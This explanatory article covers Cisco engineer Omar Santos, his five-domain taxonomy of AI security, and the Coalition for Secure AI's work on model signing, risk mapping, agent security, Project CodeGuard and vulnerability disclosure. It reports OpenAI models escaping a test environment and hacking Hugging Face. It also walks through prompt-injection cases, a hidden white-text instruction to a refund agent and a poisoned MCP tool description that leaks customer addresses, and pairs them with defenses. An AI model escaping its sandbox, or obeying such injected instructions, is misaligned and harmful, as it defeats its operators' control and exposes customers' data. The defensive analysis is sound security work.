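# Omar Santos on AI security, red teaming and the Coalition for Secure AI

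## Who is Omar Santos, and what does he mean by AI security?

Omar Santos is a Distinguished Engineer at Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, where he directs research on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) and on flaws in the company's own products. He co-chairs the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry-funded open project that publishes guidance and tools for securing AI, and he writes and teaches about ethical hacking. He uses "AI security" broadly to cover protecting AI systems from attackers, defenders' use of AI, AI governance, AI safety and responsible AI.

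Security practitioners have a practical reason to attend to Santos's views, because he has spent much of his career dealing with flaws in products that other people depend on. He has worked for years on the process Cisco uses to investigate flaws in its products, fix them and tell customers. Cisco credits him with leading the work that made the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format for security advisories, into an ISO standard. Most accounts of his career are biographies that he or his employer appears to have supplied, and they differ in small ways. For example, Duke University's *Omar Santos* credits him with over 45 academic papers, while Cisco credits him with over 50.

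### Career and posts

Santos writes in *About Omar*, a page on his website, that he deployed, tested and maintained command, control, communications, computer and intelligence systems in the US Marines. He then joined Cisco, where he has worked for more than 25 years. According to Cisco Press, he was a technical leader in its Technical Assistance Center and Worldwide Security Practice before he moved to the Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT), which handles flaws in Cisco's products. In a typical blog post from that period, published in 2015, he and his colleague Troy Fridley discussed Row Hammer, a weakness in DDR3 computer memory on which Google's Project Zero team had just published new research.

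AI became part of Santos's job gradually. In July 2023 he was a principal engineer working on vulnerability research, disclosure, bug bounties and responsible AI, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Welcomes Prominent Board Members from Cisco, Microsoft, and University of Oslo* (2023). OASIS Open is the non-profit standards body that hosts CoSAI and the CSAF committee. In a later interview for the *OASIS Board Member Spotlight Series*, Santos said he was a Distinguished Engineer and listed AI security research first among his duties, ahead of incident response and vulnerability disclosure. He said his organisation also has a forensics team and an offensive team that researches advanced attack techniques.

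His biographies differ on which outside posts he still holds. OASIS Open (2023) announced that he would join its board on 14 June 2023 for a two-year term, and by 24 July 2025 he was among the departing directors thanked in *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (OASIS Open, 2025). Cisco's *Omar Santos*, his author page on the company blog, still lists him as a board member and as co-chair of the PSIRT interest group at FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Omar Santos* and UX Magazine's *Omar Santos* describe the FIRST post as past. All three describe his leadership of the Red Team Village, the offensive-security community at the DEF CON hacker conference, as past, and Cisco's page gives its length only as "several years". His own older site still lists him as the village's leader.

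All the later biographies list Santos as a current co-chair of CoSAI, whose launch he announced on Cisco's blog in July 2024. They include those from the National Cryptologic Foundation and UX Magazine, which must have been written after he left the OASIS board. In February 2026, OASIS Open (2026) also named David LaBianca of Google as a co-chair.

### The basic terms

Cisco defines an AI vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a model, or in related software or hardware code, that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can use it to read what should be secret, alter what should stay intact, or knock out what should be running. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice to an honest user has a serious fault, but under this narrow definition the fault is a vulnerability only if somebody could exploit it to cause one of those three harms.

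An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as code, files or other programs. Agents matter to security people because a fooled agent may delete a file or move money, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would. The usual way to fool one is prompt injection, in which attackers put hostile instructions in text that the model reads, to make it do what they want. They can type the instructions into the chat window or hide them in a web page or document that the agent will open later. Hidden instructions are harder to guard against because the agent's user may be innocent. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

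Penetration testing and red teaming are both authorised attacks. A penetration tester usually examines a defined system within a fixed time and reports its exploitable flaws. A red team imitates a particular adversary with a goal, such as stealing customer records, and tests whether the defenders notice and respond. AI red teaming takes its name from this practice but refers to adversarial testing of AI systems, often for harmful outputs as well as break-ins.

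### Five domains

Santos set out his division of the field in a January 2026 post on Cisco's blog, *The Domains and Organizational Functions of AI Security*. The post introduces a paper he wrote with Jason Lish, Cisco's chief information security officer (CISO), and Larry Lidz, its vice president of software security. They start with a board asking an executive for the company's "AI security strategy". One director may mean protecting the company's models from attack, another using AI to catch hackers, and a third stopping staff from leaking data to an outside chatbot. Santos argues that this confusion leads companies to compare products that do different jobs and to spend money on the wrong objective while leaving a gap elsewhere.

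The three authors propose five domains, each with its own concerns, threat actors and controls, and usually a separate owner inside the organisation. They offer the scheme as a common vocabulary and leave detailed controls to other documents, much as the US standards agency NIST has a general Cybersecurity Framework alongside a long catalogue of specific controls. The table describes the domains using the questions in the post and Cisco's other AI security material. Its last column lists the owner one would expect in a large company, but these examples are not the authors' own.

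| Domain | Aim | Typical threat | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | Keep models, data and agents confidential, intact and available | Prompt injection, poisoned data, model theft | Product security, under the CISO |
| AI for security | Use AI to detect and stop attacks | Intruders, including those who use AI | Security operations |
| AI governance | Decide which AI the company may use, and who answers for it | Unapproved tools, breaches of regulation | Risk, legal and compliance |
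| AI safety | Prevent harmful behaviour by the system | Dangerous or false outputs, unintended actions | The team that builds the product |
| Responsible AI | Keep AI fair, transparent and accountable | Bias, concealed use of AI | An ethics or responsible-AI committee |

Suppose a retailer runs an AI customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders, writes replies and can issue refunds. It opens a message containing instructions, written in white text on a white background, to approve a refund and forward other customers' addresses.

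Stopping that attack falls under securing AI. Engineers can cap the refunds the agent may issue on its own and block its access to every record except the sender's. A filter for suspicious text would also help, but it should not be the only defense. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) recommends several independent barriers, so that the system stays protected if any one fails. The retailer uses AI for security when it runs a second model over its logs and that model flags forty refunds issued within ten minutes. Governance should come earlier, because somebody has to decide whether customer email may go to an outside model provider and who is accountable for the agent's decisions.

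Problems in the other two domains can arise without an attacker. If the agent tells a customer that a scorched heater is fine to use, the retailer has an AI safety problem. If it grants refunds less readily to people who write in broken English, or if customers never learn that a machine is answering them, the retailer has a responsible AI problem. A single security budget would be unlikely to cover all the domains, and a CISO would be the wrong person to own most of the problems in these two.

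### Objections and rival divisions

In the comments under the post, one reader asked where the prevention of prompt injection belongs. Judging by the domains' names, it belongs under securing AI. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) would also put it there, since prompt injection is a deliberate attack. Their paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, assigns unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the difference with message transmission. Alice can attach a checksum to a message m, S = CRC(m), so that Bob will notice if noise on the line has garbled it. But Eve can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so to protect against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key k, S = MAC(m, k).

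Safety and security overlap in practice. Lin and colleagues point out that a successful injection can end in a safety failure, such as harmful instructions to a user, and that an overly trusting disposition, which they class as a safety flaw, makes a model easier to inject. In the retailer's case, the product team that trains the agent to be less trusting and the security team that restricts its tools are both preventing prompt injection. The five domains are categories of work within an organisation, whereas Lin and colleagues categorise risks, and several departments may have to work on the same risk. AI for security has no counterpart in their division because it is a use of AI, and they define safety and security as properties of an AI system.

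The same reader asked who decides when governance policy conflicts with AI for security. For example, the retailer's defenders may want a model to read all customer mail for signs of fraud, while its privacy rules forbid it. Santos writes that the domains depend on one another and "must be intentionally aligned", but listing them doesn't establish which takes priority. An executive still has to settle the dispute, and the scheme helps by identifying the two owners involved.

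A different commenter liked that the taxonomy spreads ownership beyond the CISO but doubted that it matched what boards care about, which the commenter summed up as "make money, save money, stay out of jail". This objection is more damaging than the others because Santos opens with a board meeting. Directors who learn that the company has five kinds of AI problem still do not know what any of them might cost. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) comes closer to their concerns because it sorts 52 threats into nine domains and ties each domain to kinds of loss, including legal and reputational loss.

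Another commenter argued that most AI risk arises outside the model, where data enters the system, where the system retrieves documents and where it gains access to tools. Santos's five domains are named after purposes and do not show those places. The AI Defense Matrix shows them more directly. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents the matrix, which he devised with Sounil Yu, as a grid that sets eight classes of AI asset against the functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so that a security leader can find the empty cells and assign an owner to each. The two schemes are compatible, since a company could use Santos's vocabulary in the boardroom and a grid like this for engineering, and Santos says his taxonomy needs more detailed frameworks beneath it.

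The boundary between AI safety and responsible AI looks the weakest of the four. Santos says that the paper builds on an earlier Cisco framework by other staff, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025). Chang and colleagues define AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". Most people would put fairness and transparency under responsible AI, so a company that adopted both Cisco documents could classify a biased refund agent under either term. Chang and colleagues also include accountability in their definition of AI security, which overlaps with governance.

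### Books, joint papers and views on AI safety

Santos had written on ethics and governance before he gave them separate domains. Two of his books appeared in 2024. *Beyond the Algorithm*, written with Petar Radanliev, a researcher at the University of Oxford, covers AI security, privacy and ethics. *The AI Revolution in Networking, Cybersecurity, and Emerging Technologies*, written with Samer Salam and Hazim Dahir, covers the uses of AI in those fields. The technical material in both books describes systems from before agents were in wide use, so it is best read as history.

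*Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), by Radanliev, Santos, Alistair Brandon-Jones and Adam Joinson, argues that organisations must keep monitoring AI systems after approving them for launch, because the systems have unintended consequences, and must revise their rules as evidence and public demands change. The paper appeared in a journal in March 2024, and *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of responsible AI in the public sector, cites it. Radanliev, Santos and Ani (2025) found that organisations were adopting generative AI in critical national infrastructure faster than their safeguards matured. They highlighted "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, and proposed a cycle of design, implementation, monitoring, compliance and feedback. Radanliev is the first author of both papers, so neither can be treated as a statement by Santos alone.

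Speaking for himself in the OASIS interview, Santos said that AI has immense potential for efficiency and innovation but also brings many risks. He noted the growing number of European and American rules on AI security, privacy and ethics, but said that regulation is not enough and that organisations must themselves build trustworthy systems and take responsibility for reducing the risks.

Santos's taxonomy has room for misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, but he says little about it. Lin and colleagues put misalignment and existential risk under AI safety, and on that reading both would fall in Santos's fourth domain. His post uses milder examples, namely harmful outputs and the guardrails that block them. Chang and colleagues also mention alignment in their definition, but the safety half of their framework is a list of 25 categories of harmful content.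 Such a list would miss an agent that quietly works towards the wrong goal while producing inoffensive text.

Santos gives no view on loss of control over AI or on catastrophic risk in either the post or the interview, and his silence doesn't indicate what he thinks. The closest topic he addresses is the oversight of agents. According to the hosts' summary of a podcast with him, UX Magazine's *Siloed Security?*, software that agents write on the fly will need security built into the environment where the agents run, constant human oversight, and a way to simulate an action's outcome before it is allowed.

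## What is the Coalition for Secure AI, and what has it produced with Santos as co-chair?

CoSAI's members are mostly technology and security companies, with a few universities. According to Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, it launched at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024, after Google had spent about a year assembling it. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz.

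In its charter, CoSAI (2024) complained that developers had to work with "a patchwork of guidelines and standards" that often contradicted one another. Santos made the same complaint in nearly the same words in his launch post for Cisco, so it is better read as the coalition's position than as his own. He added that practitioners should be able to use up-to-date controls "without needing to become experts in every facet of AI security".

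The charter covers attacks such as model theft, poisoned training data, prompt injection and the extraction of confidential information. It excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias, and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages. If the retailer's agent tells a customer that a scorched heater is safe to use, that falls outside the charter. Of Santos's five domains, CoSAI works mainly on securing AI and on the security side of governance.

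### Who decides what

Sponsors pay for the coalition, and anyone may join the technical work for free. In November 2025 it had more than 40 industry partners, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). Ten were premier sponsors, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Meta joined them in February 2026 (CoSAI, 2026).

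OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), not the charter, set out the powers of the Project Governing Board, and they apply to every project of this kind. Each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the board. The board elects the chairs and approves every official release, and it may not delegate either task. It can narrow or clarify the charter's scope but cannot widen it.

A Technical Steering Committee advises the board. Under the governance document CoSAI (2024) adopted that August, the board decides which workstreams exist and what each is for. The committee then plans the work with the board and picks the workstream leads. When a workstream finishes a paper, both bodies get five days to review it. The committee votes, and the board then has three to five days to reach consensus. A sponsor can object in that time, but the board can hardly check a technical paper in detail.

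A co-chair has limited power and cannot approve a paper alone or dictate what a workstream writes. The board chooses one or two chairs from among its members and can remove them at any time by majority vote. Chairs call meetings, run the board's decision-making, support the people who maintain the project's files, and deal with OASIS staff, contributors and the public. Without a chair, the board can do nothing except elect a new one.

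Santos co-chaired CoSAI with David LaBianca of Google for much of its life. In July 2026 CoSAI's GitHub page still listed both men as co-chairs. By November, CoSAI's *Leadership Team* marked only Santos as a co-chair, did not list LaBianca, and listed Amanda Walker in Google's seat. Since chairs must sit on the board, LaBianca has probably left the post. The rules allow the board to continue with one chair. However, the page is not fully up to date, as its biography of Santos still calls him a member of the OASIS board, which he left in 2025.

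### The four workstreams

The first workstream deals with the AI supply chain. Most companies run models that somebody else trained, and they cannot easily tell what went into a model or whether anyone altered it before they received it. The workstream addresses this mainly with a method for signing models.

The second workstream prepares defenders. The charter asked it to work out what companies must invest in to counter AI models' growing skill at hacking. Its main paper, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, is narrower, covering how security teams can protect their own AI systems and which existing frameworks suit which jobs. The workstream also wrote the AI Incident Response Framework of October 2025.

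The third workstream covers risk governance. Its Risk Map shows companies that want to use AI which risks they run and who should deal with them.

CoSAI added the fourth workstream, on agentic systems, after its launch. The workstream's first notable output was a set of design principles, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* summarises. Under these principles, agents should have only the permissions their purpose requires, fail in predictable ways, and record everything they do. Papers on connecting agents to tools and giving agents identities followed in 2026.

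### Model signing

A digital signature does a similar job to the keyed code that protects Alice's message to Bob, but the two sides don't need to share a secret. The producer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A model is harder to sign than a message because it consists of many files, some of them very large. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends one signature over a list of all the files.

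1. The producer computes a hash of each file, hᵢ = H(fᵢ). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the file. Computers can hash many files at once and can split the largest into pieces.
2. The producer collects the file names and hashes in a manifest, M, and puts it into a standard form, so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest, σ = Sign(private key, M), and stores the signature in a separate file along with the material needed to check it. The key may be a traditional long-lived one, or the producer may use a short-lived certificate, which is of less use to a thief.
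4. The user checks whether the signer is somebody the organisation trusts, and then whether σ is valid for M.
5. The user hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches.

Users should repeat the check just before loading the model, because someone may have altered it in storage. A company that fine-tunes the model also becomes a producer and should sign the new version.

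A valid signature proves that a particular party signed these exact files, but not that the model is accurate, fair or robust. If an attacker poisoned the training data without the producer noticing, the producer will sign the poisoned model and every check will succeed. The same happens if a dishonest employee alters the model between training and signing, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible.

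Producers can also attach signed claims, such as a benchmark score. The signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true, but a user who catches the producer lying can stop trusting that producer.

The paper overstates the benefits of signing in places. It says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature might well have the opposite effect, because it is good evidence that the producer released the faulty files. The paper also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only for users who check the signature and reject unsigned files, and even they could receive an old, validly signed version with known faults.

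CoSAI describes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the first, a company signs each model as a single object. At the second, it links a model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, so that an investigator can trace a fault to its source. At the third, it adds detailed signed claims that software can use to enforce policy, for example by refusing any model trained on an unapproved dataset.

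### From a risk to a control

The Risk Map began at Google, which donated it to CoSAI in September 2025 along with other data from its Secure AI Framework, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). It has four parts: the components of an AI system, the risks to them, the controls that reduce those risks, and seven "personas", or roles, such as model provider and application developer.

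Users start by choosing their role in the map's explorer. The retailer from the last section builds an application on another company's model, so its engineers would choose "application developer" and see the linked risks and controls. One of those risks is prompt injection, and one of its controls is adversarial training and testing, which means attacking the model with hostile inputs and training it to resist them. The entry for that control lists who is responsible for it (model providers and application developers), the stages where it applies (training, evaluation and running), and the other risks it helps with, including leaks of sensitive data. It also points to matching entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI.

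Unlike Santos's five domains, the map shows where in a system each risk arises. CoSAI argues in its documentation that the field has concentrated too much on the model, and the map also covers data, infrastructure and applications. It also gives each risk a single name, where people had used "prompt injection", "instruction hijacking" and "prompt hacking" for much the same thing.

But the retailer cannot tell from the map what to do first. The explorer has no scores, and a link between a control and a risk does not show how much of the risk the control removes. An engineer still has to know, for example, that adversarial training makes prompt injection harder but does not stop it, while a hard limit on refunds caps the loss even when an injection succeeds. CoSAI does publish the map as data files that software can read, so companies can build their own rankings and automatic checks on top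 of it.

### Agents, tools and responsibility

The January 2026 paper is about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. According to a third-party reference page, *CoSAI*, the paper covers 40 threats in 12 categories. The page is a weak source, since it wrongly dates CoSAI's founding to Google's donation of the Risk Map.

A well-known attack called tool poisoning shows why MCP needs its own guidance. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools with descriptions in ordinary language, which the model uses to choose a tool. Suppose the retailer connects its agent to an outside server that converts currencies, and the server's operator adds a sentence to the tool's description telling the agent to look up the customer's address and include it in every request. The employee who asks for a conversion probably never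 sees the description, but the model processes it and may follow the instruction, as with any other prompt injection. If it does, the agent sends the address to the outside server in a request that looks routine.

The retailer can defend itself at several points in this chain. It can have someone review each description before the agent receives it, store a hash of the approved text, and block the tool if the text changes. This would catch a server that switches to a malicious description after approval, but not one whose first description fooled the reviewer. So the retailer should also block any agent session that uses outside tools from accessing customer records, and check outgoing requests for data that a currency converter doesn't need.

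In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) lists three more papers from the spring. *The Future of Agentic Security*, published in March, argues that companies already run "swarms" of autonomous agents and explains what securing them would require. Swarms make prompt injection worse because one compromised agent can pass the attacker's instructions to others that trust it.

The April paper covers agents' identity and access. Many agents use the login of the person they work for. They can then do everything that person can, and the logs do not show which of them took an action. Giving the refund agent its own identity would let the retailer restrict it, watch it and shut it off without locking out an employee.

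The AI Shared Responsibility Framework, published in May, covers who must secure what when several companies supply parts of one system. If the refund agent leaks addresses, the fault could lie with the firm that trained the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the supplier of a tool, or the retailer that connected them all. If a contract doesn't specify who is responsible, each party may assume that another has dealt with the risk.

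### Santos's own part

*Signing ML Artifacts* does not list Santos as a contributor. Its editors came from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, and the workstream's leads from Cohere, Wiz and Microsoft. Cisco's Vinay Bansal leads the second workstream with Josiah Hagen of Trend Micro.

One contribution that is clearly Santos's own is an article on using the Risk Map, which CoSAI publicised around the end of 2025. He proposes four phases, beginning with an assessment based on the user's persona and ending with building the controls into the company's software development. This fits his background in product security, where a list of risks does little good until someone ties it to the process engineers use to ship code. His employer also donated Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding agents, in February 2026.

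### Is the coalition worth having?

CoSAI's guidance is voluntary, and CoSAI does not inspect anyone's systems. CoSAI labels *Signing ML Artifacts* as a non-standards work product, so the paper is advice and not an OASIS standard.

The coalition's sponsors also have money at stake. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models and services that need securing, while several smaller members, such as QuilrAI and Zenity, sell products for controlling agents. This conflict of interest matters most for shared responsibility, where a model provider gains from any rule that moves duties to its customers. It matters less for model signing, because the recommended format is open and free. But the vendors know how their systems fail, and the board includes companies that mainly buy AI, such as the health insurer Humana. Readers of the shared responsibility framework would still benefit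 from comparing it with their own contracts.

CoSAI has also added to the documents that a defender might have to read. Its charter had described the patchwork of guidance as a problem, and almost two years later guidance was being published faster than anyone was coordinating it. Representatives of the main standards efforts therefore met in Arlington in April 2026 and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). The founders include CoSAI, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software and AI risks. They plan to share their schedules and agree on definitions of basic terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk".

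CoSAI has responded to the charge of fragmentation in part by joining MOSAIC and by bringing OWASP, the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance onto its steering committee, so that they can see and influence its plans. These are sensible steps, but MOSAIC is deliberately light and cannot make any founder withdraw a competing document. A better sign of success would be two bodies publishing a joint paper on a subject they would once have covered separately.

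CoSAI's members keep starting new projects. In July 2026, NVIDIA and nearly 40 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, days after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Cisco and Microsoft joined, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did not, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026). By August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

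Unlike CoSAI, the alliance mainly wants to build defensive tools, and it argues that defenders need open models they can inspect and run themselves. The Hugging Face attack helped its case. Safety filters made American models less useful for repelling the intruders, so the company turned to an open-weight Chinese one. Muncaster quotes a sceptic, Kevin Kirkwood of the security firm Exabeam, who said that the leading model developers "need to be at the table". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have seats on CoSAI's board, an advantage the larger alliance lacked at its launch.

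Cisco and OpenAI then launched Shirudo, an open-source tool, on 23 November 2026 under a new Secure Infrastructure Project of their own. Companies can take weeks to patch a serious flaw, but attackers with AI can exploit one much faster. Shirudo lets an AI agent protect a running Linux system in the meantime. Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, explains that it uses eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the core of the operating system. The agent studies what the software is doing, tries out a rule in monitoring mode, and then deploys it as a signed "shield" within milliseconds. OpenAI reports that in a controlled test, a shield written by its Codex coding tool blocked an attack on a search service without a restart.

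One blocked attack is weak evidence that Shirudo works, but outsiders can test whether it stops an exploit. Guidance is harder to judge. The best example of adoption in CoSAI's own papers is NVIDIA, which has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. This shows that signing works at scale, but it doesn't show that CoSAI persuaded anyone to do it. NVIDIA began six months before CoSAI published its paper, and had helped define the signing format at a different body, the Open Source Security Foundation.

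GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, are a rough measure of developers' interest. In July 2026 the repository for the agentic workstream had 120 stars, and the one containing the Risk Map had 92. Those are small numbers for a coalition of this size, though a security manager who reads a PDF has no reason to star a repository. CoSAI's review of its second year lists papers, interest groups and new partners, but does not name an organisation that changed its practice because of them.

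## How does he propose to prevent, disclose and respond to flaws in AI systems?

AI coding agents write much of the code that companies now ship, and they repeat bad practices found in their training data. They put passwords in source files, use outdated encryption and accept user input without checking it. Project CodeGuard, which Cisco released as open source in October 2025, gives these agents security advice to use while they write code, so that fewer flaws get into it.

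In a post for CoSAI, Santos (2026) explains that CodeGuard's advice comes as rules and skills. A rule is a plain-text file of instructions that the coding tool adds to the agent's prompt. A company can apply it to all its work, to one project, or only to certain kinds of file. A skill is a package of more detailed advice that the agent loads when a task, such as validating certificates, needs it. Rules suit short bans that always hold, such as the ban on passwords in code. Skills keep the prompt short, but they help only if the agent loads them at the right time. CodeGuard's main skill leaves little to the agent's judgement, because its description on Tessl's *software-security* page instructs agents to use it whenever they write, review or modify code.

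Each coding tool uses its own file format, so CodeGuard's developers write a rule once and a script translates it for Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other tools. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks an agent for a function that looks up orders by customer name. The rule on input validation should lead the agent to send the name to the database separately from the command, so that the database won't run a command typed into the name field. A second agent can use the same rule to review the function. Cisco warned at the release that the rules do not guarantee secure code or replace human review.

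Cisco donated Project CodeGuard to CoSAI on 9 February 2026. According to OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026), a special interest group within the risk governance workstream now develops it. Santos argued that the move would keep CodeGuard neutral between coding tools and bring in experts from other companies. He was both a Cisco employee and co-chair of the board that received the donation.

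### Does CodeGuard work?

The most detailed evidence comes from Cisco. In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, Thomas Bartlett describes a test of two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5, only one of which could retrieve 22 CodeGuard rules through an MCP server. The team gave both agents the same 2,717 prompts, then used static analysis to search the code for known dangerous patterns without running it. This produced 415 findings for the agent without the rules and 264 for the agent with them, a 36.4% reduction.

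| Benchmark | Prompts | Findings, without and with rules | Reduction | Findings per 100 prompts | Snippets with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP-style | 680 | 107, 65 | 39.3% | 15.7, 9.6 | 88.8%, 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66, 27 | 59.1% | 54.5, 22.3 | 68.6%, 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242, 172 | 28.9% | 12.6, 9.0 | 91.2%, 93.1% |
| All | 2,717 | 415, 264 | 36.4% | 15.3, 9.7 | about 90%, about 93% |

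All three reductions were statistically significant. Cisco's team wrote the OWASP-style prompts to match its own rules, so a good result there was likely. The result on SecurityEval is more impressive because academics at Notre Dame wrote that benchmark, but it is also the smallest of the three. CyberSecEval, from Meta, supplied 70% of the prompts and showed the smallest gain, about two more clean snippets in every hundred.

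Bartlett acknowledges most of the test's limits. The people who made the rules also ran the test, and they used one model that is now more than a year old. Scanners miss real flaws and flag harmless code, and no human expert checked the snippets. Most snippets were single files, but many serious flaws come from how the parts of a system fit together.

The design has two further weaknesses. The team told only the CodeGuard agent to look for coding guidelines before writing anything. That instruction may have made the agent more careful regardless of what the rules contained. A third agent with a one-line request for secure code would have helped to test this. Bartlett also doesn't report testing whether the code worked. In one example, the baseline agent loaded a user's data with pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's code when loaded. The CodeGuard agent used JSON instead, which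 is safer because it carries only data. But loading would fail if the sender still used pickle, and a scanner would not detect the problem.

AI-written code does worse on tests that check both function and security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six leading agents. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. The tasks differ from Bartlett's, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure, and that better models have not removed the need for something like CodeGuard.

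There are few outside tests of CodeGuard itself. Tessl, a company that runs a package manager for skills, reports that Claude Code scored 1.79 times as high on security scenarios with CodeGuard as without it. Tessl benefits when people install skills, so its test is only partly independent. A larger study, *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026), tested 37 public security skills with four models on 100 real flaws in the Linux kernel. It measured how well agents find flaws, not how well they avoid writing them. Results varied widely by skill and model, and the better skills usually had the agent list many possible flaws, then check each one. A company should therefore test CodeGuard with its own model and code before relying on it.

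### Disclosing a flaw

When a product ships with a flaw, its maker has to tell customers. The maker usually begins with an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which numbers each publicly known flaw so that people know they are discussing the same one. Cisco was among the first companies with authority to issue these numbers. The maker then publishes an advisory that lists the affected products and the remedy.

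A large company may receive thousands of advisories a year, and somebody has to compare each one with what the company runs. CSAF lets software do much of this comparison. A CSAF advisory is a file in the JSON data format that lists products, flaws, and the status of each product for each flaw. The statuses can follow a profile called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), which defines four statuses.

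A supplier of retail software might discover a flaw in a library for unpacking compressed files that lets an attacker run code on the machine by uploading a malicious file. If four of the supplier's products include the library, the supplier's advisory might contain the following.

| Product | VEX status | What the advisory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Order Gateway 3.1 | Affected | Upgrade to 3.2, and block uploads until then |
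| Order Gateway 3.2 | Fixed | This version has the corrected library |
| Returns Desk 2.0 | Not affected | The product never runs the faulty part of the library |
| Stock Scanner 1.4 | Under investigation | The supplier will update the advisory |

A tool that checked only each product's list of components would flag every product containing the faulty library. With the VEX statuses, the retailer can upgrade the gateway, leave the returns software alone and monitor the scanner. "Not affected" is the most useful status but also the riskiest, because if the supplier is wrong, its customers will do nothing about a real flaw. VEX therefore requires suppliers to give a reason when they use that status.

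CSAF 2.0 became an OASIS standard in November 2022. Clark (2025) confirmed in *ISO page for possible future CSAF* that it became the international standard ISO/IEC 20153:2025 at the end of February 2025. Santos co-chaired the CSAF committee with Justin Murphy of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Common Security Advisory Framework v2.0 Approved as an ISO/IEC International Standard* (2025). The committee also included Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and others, so the standard is joint work that he helped to lead.

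VEX helps little with a product so old that its maker no longer examines it. OpenEoX, another OASIS project, is meant to fill this gap with a common machine-readable format for the dates when a maker stops selling a product, stops fixing its security flaws and ends all support. The retailer's software could then identify the products that nobody will patch, so that the retailer could replace them before the next flaw appears.

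### The CVE programme since April 2025

All of this depends on CVE numbers, and the programme that issues them nearly lost its funding contract in April 2025. The US government pays MITRE, a non-profit, to run it. The $57.8 million contract was due to expire on 16 April, and CISA extended it by 11 months at the last minute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. CISA later said the problem was contract administration, not a shortage of money.

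Santos argued for the programme that same day in *The Need for a Strong CVE Program* on Cisco's blog. He said open-source software would suffer most from its loss. Cisco had a product security team before CVE existed and could keep publishing its own advisories, but volunteer projects lack those resources. Without shared numbers, two researchers might report the same flaw under different names, and users might patch it late or not at all. Santos thanked CISA for the extension and welcomed the new CVE Foundation because it would end the programme's dependence on a single sponsor.

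The CVE programme's funding now looks safer, but the dependence remains. Brumfield (2026) reported in March, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to sources, the programme had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. CISA does not want to hand over control. Nick Andersen, its cybersecurity chief, wrote in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the programme's future belongs to the agency.

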